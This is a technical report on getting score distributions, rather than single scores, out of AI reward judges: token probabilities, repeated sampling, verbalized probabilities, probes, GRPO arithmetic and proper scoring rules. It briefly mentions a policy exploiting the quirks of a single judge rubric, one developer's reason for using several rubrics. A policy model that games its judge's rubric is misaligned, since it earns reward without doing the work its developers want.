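# Eliciting score distributions instead of single scores from AI reward judges

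## What does an AI judge report, and what would a distribution add?

A reward judge is an AI model that grades another AI model's output, either to provide a reward in training or to choose among several outputs. The model being trained is called the policy. Developers use reward judges when no program can check the work. A program can compare the final answer to an algebra problem with the answer key, and unit tests can show whether code behaves correctly, but an essay or a literature review has no answer key. People can grade such work, but training requires a very large number of grades.

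Most reward judges report a point score, which is a single number, such as 4 out of 5, with no indication of uncertainty. A judge could instead report a score distribution, which gives a probability for every score on the scale, such as 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5.

Recent reports from AI developers show how much training now relies on language models as judges. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Those models learn from large sets of human annotations and output only a number. DeepSeek now uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text and grades against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The policy, which is the model being trained, also serves as this judge, and DeepSeek trains its grading along with its other skills. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*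 (2026), Moonshot AI reports using generative judges for chat, coding agents and search agents, as "fine-grained evaluators" of qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail. It uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy cannot gain by exploiting the quirks of a single one.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reviews the published accounts of the judges behind DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, among others. None of those accounts states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

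### How a grade becomes a reward

Training code often converts a judge's grade into a reward with simple arithmetic. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge receives the question, the report and one criterion, and must return only a whole number from 0 to 4. The training code divides that number by 4, so a report that scores 3 on a criterion gets 0.75, whether the judge's second most likely score was 4 or 0. When a rubric has many criteria, the reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

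Nvidia's judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a separate score for which response is better and by how much. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia compared every pair of responses to a prompt this way and combined the results into the reward.

A widely used method for training on these rewards is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers and the judge scores every one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's average score and, in the version given in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), dividing by the group's standard deviation:

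advantage of answer *j* = (*R*ⱼ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Four answers with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If all four score 3, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so that when the group average is 0.5, a reward of 0.9 counts for more than a reward of 0.6.

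Best-of-N selection uses the judge without any training. The model writes N candidates, the judge scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For example, the search agent in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) drafts ten possible actions at each step and carries out the one its critic scores highest.

Both procedures take in one number per answer. Whatever else the judge computed on the way to that number plays no part.

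### The probabilities behind the printed score

A language model that prints a score has usually also computed probabilities for other tokens it could have printed. Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, the model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software that runs the model then either prints the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

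When a judge's next token is a grade, its probabilities on the tokens "1" to "5", rescaled to sum to one, form a score distribution. Suppose they are 5%, 10%, 40%, 35% and 10%. Greedy decoding prints "3", and the output doesn't show that "4" was almost as likely. Wang, Zhang and Choi note in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that the common practice is to take the judgment from the printed text alone, which discards the rest of the distribution. Token probabilities are one readout, or method of extracting a score from a judge. A developer can also ask the judge to write out its probabilities, or run it many times and count the scores.

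### Two responses with the same average

Four quantities describe a score distribution. The mode is the most probable score, which greedy decoding prints. The mean, or expected score, is the sum of each score times its probability. Variance measures spread and is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances from the mean. Entropy measures how unpredictable the score is. It is the negative of the sum of each score's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, and a fair coin toss has one bit.

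A judge grades two responses from 1 to 5. It puts all its probability on 3 for response A, and half on 1 and half on 5 for response B. The table compares these distributions with two others.

| Distribution | Mode | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all on 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: half on 1, half on 5 | 1 and 5, tied | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Half on 3, half on 4 | 3 and 4, tied | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
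| One fifth on each score | all tied | 3 | 2 | 2.32 |

A and B have the same mean but very different distributions. A is a middling response, while B is either excellent or terrible, and the judge gives no probability to B's mean score of 3. B's variance of 4 is the highest possible on this scale. Entropy doesn't reflect how extreme B is, because the formula ignores the distance between scores. An even split between 3 and 4 also has an entropy of one bit. Variance is usually more informative for ordered grades, although entropy is the natural choice when the options have no order.

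The choice of readout changes what the policy learns from B. Suppose a GRPO group contains B and three responses like A, and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. If the judge samples a score of 5 for B, the group average is 3.5, so B gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. If it samples a 1, which is equally likely, B gets −1.5 and the others get +0.5 each. With the expected score as the reward, all four responses score 3 and every advantage is zero. This removes the sampling noise, but it also removes the difference between A and B.

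Real judges seldom produce a distribution as wide as B, which would have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues measured the spread for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a standard set of paired responses. On the same scale, the average standard deviation was about 0.10 when the model graded immediately and 0.04 when it first wrote a short explanation. But a low average can include a few very wide distributions, and a narrow distribution may only mean that the judge is overconfident.

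### What the spread is a spread of

A score distribution is right or wrong only relative to the target distribution it is supposed to match. There are at least three candidates for that target, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

One is the judge's own inconsistency, meaning the variation in its scores when it grades the same response more than once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, gives an example. The judge, Kimi K3, graded the same replies to 100 prompts four times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. It found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of the replies usable. Over the last three passes, the verdict on 18 of the 100 replies changed at least once. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the totals for those passes differ by no more than six and make the judge look more consistent than it was.

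A distribution can also express a judge's uncertainty about a question that has a definite answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask their judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and use its probability of "correct" as the reward. With full information the probability would be 1 or 0, so anything in between reflects what the judge cannot work out. Nobody can check such a probability on a single answer, but over many answers the average probability should match the share that are correct. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

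Human graders also have real disagreements. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had experts grade the same items and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of experts averaged 0.43, and the chosen AI judge agreed with the expert panel at 0.54. Much of a judge's apparent error may therefore be disagreement among the people it is compared with.

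Some of that split will be due to carelessness, though we can't tell how much from a kappa of 0.43. But Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that qualified raters disagree partly because they differ systematically in how they define a problem, read the evidence and apply their values. The paper defines the judge's target as the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer one response to another. An ideal judge would report 50/50 on a contentious question, 80/20 where a preference is clear but not unanimous, and near certainty on an objective question. A judge trained only on majority verdicts learns to report the 80/20 case as if it were unanimous.

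The same distribution can be right for one of these targets and wrong for another. B's distribution puts half its weight on 1 and half on 5. If the response is a physics solution that deserves a 5 if its answer is correct and a 1 if it is not, a judge that cannot tell whether the answer is correct should report this distribution, provided that about half of such solutions are correct. The same report would be a bad forecast of human ratings, because physicists with the answer key would all give the same score. It might also be a false description of the judge, which could print "5" on every one of a hundred runs. If the response is instead a poem that half of its readers love and half cannot stand, B's distribution describes those readers exactly. The judge may report the same distribution on every run, and there is no hidden fact that would settle the score.

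The remedies differ too. Averaging over many runs reduces inconsistency, but it doesn't correct ignorance if the judge makes the same mistake each time. A calculator or a reference answer can supply a fact the judge lacks. None of these will make the poem's readers agree, so the developer has to decide whose ratings count and whether a response that divides people should earn a middling reward.

How often a judge favours a response over repeated runs can be a poor estimate of how many people would prefer it. Li and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, compare pairs of responses many times, and took the share of runs that favoured a response as its probability. The typical (root-mean-square) error against the target preferences was about 0.35 with either ten or thirty runs. Extra runs measured the judge's own inconsistency more precisely, but the target was the split of opinion among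 raters. A limitation is that these raters were simulated, with another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, voting as randomly chosen personas. The researchers' explanation is that nothing in a judge's ordinary training pushes its vote shares or token probabilities to match the spread of opinion in a population, and this would hold for human raters too.

### The question

Even in a process that takes in one number per response, a distribution could be useful in two ways. Its expected score may be a more accurate or less noisy reward than the printed score. Developers could also use the spread to treat B differently from A, by lowering B's score, leaving B out of training, or sending it to a person.

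The rest of this report is about whether reporting the distribution improves the reward, and whether the spread is useful even where it does not. If the expected score and the printed score are nearly always the same, a policy will learn much the same from either. But a person checking the grades would still want to know that one 3 meant "middling" and another meant "either a 1 or a 5".

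## How is a score distribution obtained from a judge?

A developer can get a score distribution from token probabilities, from repeated runs, or from probabilities the judge writes out, called "verbalized" probabilities. A fourth method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations. The four methods can give quite different distributions for the same judge and response.

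| Readout | What it requires | Cost of one distribution | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the judge's logits or probabilities | One run | Probability on tokens that are not scores; scores that span two tokens; a very narrow distribution after written reasoning |
| Repeated sampling | The printed score | One run per sample | Misses unlikely scores; expensive |
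| Verbalized distribution | The printed text | One run with a slightly longer output | Totals that don't add up to 100%; round numbers |
| Trained head or probe | The judge's activations, and graded examples for training | One run with no writing, after training | Copies the errors in its training labels |

### Token probabilities

For this readout, the prompt contains the response and the grading instructions and ends where the score should come, for example after "Score:". The software runs the judge once, converts the next-token logits to probabilities, and rescales the probabilities of the score tokens, as in the previous section.

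G-Eval (Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. It used language models to grade summaries and dialogue, and replaced the printed score with the expected score. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) reports that G-Eval's scores agreed with human judgments better than those of earlier automatic metrics.

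In the invented example below, a judge grades on a scale from 1 to 5. The non-score token "The" also has a high logit, because the judge might begin a sentence instead of giving a number. All other tokens have negligible probability.

| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
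| 3 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 43.6% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| The | 3.0 | 20.1 | 16.0% | removed |

Greedy decoding would print "3". The expected score is 3.33, with a standard deviation of 0.81.

Rescaling assumes that the missing 16% would have gone to the five scores in the same proportions. That is a reasonable guess when the missing share is small. But if the score tokens held only 2% of the probability, rescaling would still produce an ordinary-looking distribution. A careful developer records the score tokens' total probability before rescaling and rejects the grade if it is low.

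The software also has to find the token that contains the score. A judge that writes an explanation first may mention several numbers before its verdict. Wang and colleagues look for a fixed format such as "Rating A:" where the prompt asks for one. Otherwise they use the last position where score tokens have more than half of the probability. If there is no such position, their code records the lowest score, 1. This does little harm in a benchmark if it is rare, but in training it would penalize the policy for the judge's formatting error. For the open models that graded without an explanation, they avoided the problem by writing the start of the judge's answer themselves, so that the next token had to be the score.

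Temperature also changes the distribution. Software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of "3" in the example from 52% to 71% for the same judge and response.

Some models treat "10" as a single token, but others, including the Qwen models, write one digit at a time. For these models, the probability of the token "1" covers both a score of 1 and a score of 10. Suppose a judge puts 70% on "9" and 30% on "1", and would follow the "1" with a "0" 90% of the time. Reading only the first token gives an expected score of 6.6. The correct figure is 9.03, because the probability of a 10 is 30% × 90% = 27%, and only 3% belongs to a score of 1. To calculate this, the software must also supply the "1" and read the probabilities for the token after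 it. A scale from 1 to 9, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their tests, avoids the problem.

A similar problem arises when a judge grades two responses in one output. The second score depends on the first, so its probabilities apply only when the judge has given that first score. To get the full joint distribution, a developer would have to insert each possible first score and read the probabilities of the second. Wang and colleagues considered this practical for models on their own machines but not for a paid service, where the cost grows with the number of possible scores. They instead ran the judge once, using the most probable first score.

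Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens, which cuts off the tails of the distribution. Results from *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much a developer loses without these probabilities. The system combines the outputs of six small judges to rank responses. Its average Spearman correlation with human ratings (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.26 when it had only the judges' printed scores and 0.37 when it also had each judge's expected score.

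### Repeated sampling

A developer who cannot see a judge's token probabilities can estimate the score distribution by running the judge many times at a temperature above zero and counting how often each score appears. G-Eval did this with 20 samples per grade from GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

If the runs are independent, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs:

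standard error = σ / √*n*

Halving the standard error of a judge's mean score takes four times as many runs. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 4 runs give a standard error of 0.5, 16 give 0.25 and 64 give 0.125.

The shape of the distribution is harder to estimate than its average. If a judge gives a certain score 10% of the time, eight runs have a 43% chance of missing it entirely. Even with 64 runs, the estimate of that 10% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. An even split between two scores is much easier to detect. If the judge is equally likely to give a 1 or a 5, as with response B in the previous section, eight runs would all agree less than 1% of the time.

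In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Each judge graded each solution 64 times, writing a critique and a score from 1 to 10 each time. The researchers then drew smaller sets of runs and compared their averages with the average of all 64. With eight or more runs, the mean difference was below 5% of the scale, or half a point. Eight runs are therefore enough to estimate a judge's own average score fairly well, but not to tell whether that average is right.

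Half a point may still be too much for training, where answers to the same prompt often get similar scores. Repeated runs also use many tokens. In the same experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used about 2,900 tokens per run and Qwen3-235B used about 12,200. Eight runs of the Qwen judge therefore take almost 100,000 tokens to grade one solution, and a GRPO group contains several solutions.

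### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

Many judges reason in writing before they grade, including the ones that DeepSeek and Nvidia use. For such a judge, the token probabilities at the end of the reasoning can be very misleading. The judge could have written many different lines of reasoning, or traces, about the same response, and its full score distribution is an average over all of them:

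P(score | response) = Σ P(trace | response) × P(score | response, trace)

The sum is over every possible trace. Reading the token probabilities after the judge writes one trace gives only the last factor, the score distribution given that trace.

Suppose a proof contains a subtle error, and the judge detects it in half of its traces. When it does, it puts 95% on a score of 2 and 5% on a 3. When it doesn't, it puts 95% on a 5 and 5% on a 4. After either kind of trace, the score looks almost certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But the full distribution over both kinds of trace has a standard deviation of about 1.5, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether the judge will detect the error, and the reasoning settles that before the judge prints a score.

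The narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o also appears in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, and in a second task. The table gives the average standard deviations on RewardBench, the set of paired responses they used, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grading one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, choosing the better of two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
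| Llama-3.1-8B, grading one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the better of two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

On the original 1-to-9 scale, the spread of GPT-4o's scores for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When it reasoned before choosing between two responses, almost no uncertainty remained.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge committing to a single trace. That fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a more benign explanation, that reasoning sometimes removes real uncertainty. A judge that has worked through a calculation should be more certain of its grade than one that has only read the answer. Telling the two explanations apart would require sampling many traces for each response and checking whether they lead to the same score, but the experiment used only one trace per response. The spread without reasoning can't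 substitute for the full distribution either, because it describes a judge that hasn't reasoned about the response.

The practical remedy is to combine the first two readouts by sampling several traces, reading the token probabilities after each, and averaging them. This is somewhat more precise than counting printed scores, because each trace contributes a whole distribution instead of a single score. But when each distribution puts nearly all its probability on one score, the two methods give almost the same result and require about as many runs.

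### Verbalized distributions

A judge can also write its distribution as text. It might be prompted to give a percentage for each score from 1 to 5, in a fixed format such as JSON so that a program can read it. In simpler versions, the judge gives a best guess and a range, or one probability that the answer is correct. This works with any service, takes one run and adds a few dozen tokens to the output.

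Asking the judge to state percentages also avoids the problem with single traces, in principle. A judge that writes "I could not verify the third step" can account for that doubt in its percentages. Token probabilities reflect the doubt only if it makes the judge's prediction of the next number less certain.

But the percentages a judge writes may not match the scores it gives. For example, a judge may write "60% for a 4" but give a 4 in 95 out of 100 runs when asked for a single score. The percentages are also sampled, so they can change from run to run. A later section covers the evidence on whether they are better calibrated than token probabilities.

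The judge's percentages may not add up to 100, or it may leave out a score or add a comment that breaks the format. If it writes 50% for a 3, 40% for a 4 and 20% for a 5, the program can divide each by 110% to correct the total, but this hides the judge's inconsistency. A developer also needs a rule for outputs that the program can't read. As with missing score tokens, a default grade of 1 would penalise the model being graded for the judge's mistake.

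A less obvious problem is that judges can favour round numbers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade on a scale from 1 to 99, and found that after reasoning it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each of their immediate neighbours. The 19 multiples of 5 therefore held about two thirds of the probability. Wang and colleagues tested scores, but a judge that states probabilities as percentages uses the same number tokens and probably favours multiples of 5 too. If so, a stated 80% may mean anything from 76% to 84%, and many answers in a GRPO group will get identical rewards.

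### Trained heads and probes

The remaining readout uses the judge's hidden states instead of its text. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as input. For a scale with five scores, it can compute five weighted sums of the numbers and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. A reward model's output layer, or head, works similarly, but it usually computes a single weighted sum, which is the score. Developers often train the head together with the rest of the model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

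Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a probe with two other readouts on the same models. The judge saw a question, a response and one criterion from a rubric, and had to decide whether the response met the criterion. In the first readout the judge wrote its verdict. The second compared the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is the rescaling method from above with only two options. The third was a probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token:

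P(criterion met) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The labels came from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the layer by testing on a separate set of questions.

The table shows how well each readout reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on science questions. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 1 for perfect agreement.

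| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest without one. Xie and colleagues conclude that small models' hidden states contain useful information about quality that doesn't reliably appear in their output. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on roughly 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, while the other two readouts were trained on none. When the researchers also trained the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written verdicts improved from 0.443 to 0.708, still clearly below the probe. On a second dataset of general questions, however, the same training raised the model's written verdicts to 90% weighted accuracy,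 slightly above the 88% the probe reached on the model without that training.

A probe takes little computing time to run because the judge only reads the prompt. During training, an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts used 10.7 times as much computing time as the 1.7B judge with a probe. But a probe needs an open model, a set of labels, and new training whenever the judge changes. The 1.7B judge's probe estimates how likely GPT-4o is to judge that a response meets a criterion, so it will reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes with high confidence. In a check of 600 decisions from the general dataset, human reviewers agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

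### How the scale and the prompt change the result

Every readout depends on how the developer sets up the question. Liu and colleagues tested five scales (1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100) on 30 combinations of a judge and a dataset. Each scale matched human ratings best in at least one combination, and they conclude that no scale is reliably best.

That result would be likely even if the scale made no difference. Each scale would then win about six of the 30 combinations by luck, and the chance that any would win none is below 1%. A better test is whether a developer can find the right scale in advance. On 24 combinations, Liu and colleagues used part of the data to choose the scale and the method of extracting the score, then measured the correlation with human ratings on the rest. The average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using the expected score on a 1–10 scale and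 0.149 for the same method on a 1–5 scale. The best choice in hindsight would have reached 0.257. Giving larger datasets more weight increases the advantage over the 1–10 scale, with averages of 0.167 and 0.100 respectively. It seems worth testing a few scales on graded examples from the task, but much of the variation between scales is hard to predict.

A very fine scale can distort the shape of the distribution. GPT-4o tends to give multiples of 5, so its distributions on a 1–99 scale have many separate peaks. Wang and colleagues measured this as the share of extra probability needed to fill in the gaps and leave a single peak. On MT-Bench, a set of human-rated conversations, it was 0.36 on the 1–99 scale and 0.000 on the 1–9 scale when the judge reasoned before scoring. A developer searching for responses like B, which are either excellent or terrible, would therefore find many false examples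 on the 1–99 scale, but practically none on the 1–9 scale if they read the token probabilities after a single trace.

The wording of the prompt matters too, though how much depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues tried three wordings on two small judges, and the average correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.32. Son and colleagues found much less variation when they compared their 1–10 prompt with a 0–7 prompt for grading proofs and another that asked only whether the solution was correct. The rankings from the three prompts correlated with one another at 0.91 or higher. Their judges were reasoning models checking mathematics, and each ranking was based on 64 runs per solution, which removes most of the random noise. A single run of a small judge on a matter of taste is likely to be far more sensitive to wording.

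Some judges hardly use most of the scale. In the same study, the two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores widely, but the two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions a score near 10, even though half of the solutions were wrong. This ceiling effect is a problem for GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of identical scores. If the scores are 10, 10, 10 and 9, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last answer an advantage of −1.7, the same as if it had scored 1. Averaging many runs helps because it reveals small differences in how often a judge gives a 9. Over 64 runs, Qwen3-235B ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 69% of the time, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 71%.

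Judges may also favour certain numbers regardless of what they are grading. Asato and colleagues measured this by asking five small open models for a random number on the scale and reading the token probabilities, which ought to be equal. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the highest scores, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended towards 1. The correction they propose raises the logit of each number that the model underuses and lowers the logit of each number that it overuses:

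corrected logit of *y* = logit of *y* + λ × (log *U*(*y*) − log *P*random(*y*))

*U*(*y*) is the equal share each number should get, *P*random(*y*) is the share it actually gets in the random-number test, and λ sets the strength of the correction. When λ is 1, the correction is equivalent to dividing each score's probability by its share in the random-number test and rescaling.

Suppose the judge in the first example produces "random" numbers from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 40%, 20% and 15%. The correction lowers the probability of a 3 from 52% to 32% and raises the probability of a 4 from 31% to 39%. The most likely score changes from 3 to 4, but the expected score rises only slightly, from 3.33 to 3.38.

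The researchers chose λ using examples with human scores, and added the grading instructions to the random-number prompt because the numbers a model tends to produce depend on the task. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for grading summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for judging how similar two sentences are. Most of the second gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average.

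The correction did little for grading chatbot responses, the task most like a reward judge's. The correlation went from 0.13 to 0.14. Most of the models gave most responses a 3, while the human raters' most common score was 4. But these models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction treated 3 as underused and raised its probability further.

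## How can a judge be rewarded for reporting its true uncertainty?

A judge can output a distribution that doesn't reflect its true uncertainty. To get honest reports, a developer has to grade them so that an honest report earns the best grade.

Weather forecasting had this problem long before AI did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau noted that forecasters could "hedge" by working out which forecast would score well, which is often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a scoring method that would never give forecasters a reason to state anything but their real opinion.

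Statisticians now call such a method a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a reported distribution and the outcome that follows, and returns a grade. Here the grade is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcomes have probabilities *q* and reports probabilities *p*. By the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty, calculated with *q*, than the honest report *p* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. A rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

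Training lowers an AI judge's average penalty over many examples. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that average is lowest when the judge reports how often each outcome occurs among the responses it cannot tell apart. This does not require the judge to have beliefs in the human sense.

### Why squaring works and a straight line doesn't

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the final answer to a problem is correct. Let *y* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The binary Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, (*p* − *y*)². If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

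*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The judge's report affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

A developer might think it simpler to use the plain gap, |*p* − *y*|, which amounts to rewarding the judge with whatever probability it gave to the right answer. The expected penalty is then

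*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*)

This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is always at one end. The best report is 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if *q* is below one half. Gneiting and Raftery call this linear rule improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

The table gives the expected penalties when the true probability is 0.7. It includes the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the outcome that occurred.

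| Report | Squared gap (Brier) | Plain gap (linear) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the linear rule, a judge that knows it is wrong 30% of the time still does best by claiming certainty.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, which can be seen by graphing the penalty that an honest forecaster expects against the true probability *q*. For the Brier score, this penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), a dome that is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The expected penalty for a fixed report, say 0.7, is a straight line that touches the dome at *q* = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else, so an honest report always has a lower expected penalty than a dishonest one. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every strictly proper rule has this form, building on results by McCarthy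 in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Any dome that curves downward all the way across, with no straight stretches, gives another such rule.

### Rules for a five-point scale

Three strictly proper rules are in common use for a judge that reports a probability for each score from 1 to 5:

- Brier score = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)², where *o*ⱼ is 1 for the score that occurred and 0 for the others
- log score = −ln *p*ᵢ, where *i* is the score that occurred
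- ranked probability score = Σ (*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)², where *P*ₖ is the stated probability of a score of *k* or lower, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the actual score was *k* or lower and 0 otherwise

The ranked probability score is the sum of four binary Brier scores, one for each of the probabilities the judge gives to a score of at most 1, at most 2, at most 3 and at most 4. Each Brier score is lowest on average when the judge states the true probability. The four true probabilities determine the whole distribution, so the ranked probability score is strictly proper too.

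These rules can distinguish between judges that ordinary error measures rate equally. Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, like response B in the opening section. One judge reports distribution A, which puts all the probability on 3, and another correctly reports distribution B, which splits it evenly between 1 and 5. Both distributions have an expected score of 3, which is 2 points from either possible score, so both judges get a squared error of 4.

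The ranked score penalizes A more than B. For A, the stated cumulative probabilities are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a 1 occurs, the correct values are all 1, and the penalty is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. If a 5 occurs, the correct values are all 0, and the penalty is again 2. For B, all four stated probabilities are 0.5, so each differs from the correct value by 0.5 in either case, and the penalty is 4 × 0.5² = 1.

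| Report, when 1 and 5 are equally likely | Squared error of the expected score | Ranked probability score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all on 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| B: half on 1, half on 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Squared error on the mean therefore elicits only the mean. It is proper because an honest distribution has the right mean, but it isn't strictly proper because many dishonest distributions have that mean too. No other penalty on the mean would help, because A and B have the same mean.

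Other error measures elicit other single features of the distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a forecaster who will be scored by absolute error should report the median. A reward for naming the exact outcome elicits only the most probable one. Gneiting's simulation shows that an error measure that doesn't match the reported feature can favor the worse-informed forecaster. One forecaster knows the process that generates a volatile asset's value and reports its true mean every day, while another always reports 0.05. The constant forecast has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), although its squared error is much higher (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number must say either which feature of the distribution is wanted or how the answer will be scored, and a prompt that asks a judge for "a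 score from 1 to 5" does neither.

One common training set-up penalizes a judge for reporting its uncertainty. Suppose the judge prints a score drawn from its distribution, and the developer penalizes the squared gap between that score and a human rating. The expected penalty is the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the judge's distribution. In the example, A still gets 4, but B gets 8, because half the time it prints a 5 when the truth is a 1 or the reverse. B is the honest judge, yet it would get a lower penalty by putting all its probability on 3. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule as improper, and a judge trained with it will learn to put all its probability on one score even when it is uncertain.

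### Near misses and wild misses

The Brier and log scores also distinguish B from A, and by a wider margin. Their weakness is that they treat the scores on a grading scale as unordered labels. Suppose the correct score is 5, and three judges each put 60% on it. The first puts the other 40% on 4, the second puts it on 1, and the third spreads it evenly over the four wrong scores.

| Remaining 40% | Brier score | Log score | Ranked probability score |
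|---|---|---|---|
| All on 4 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| All on 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 10% on each of 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

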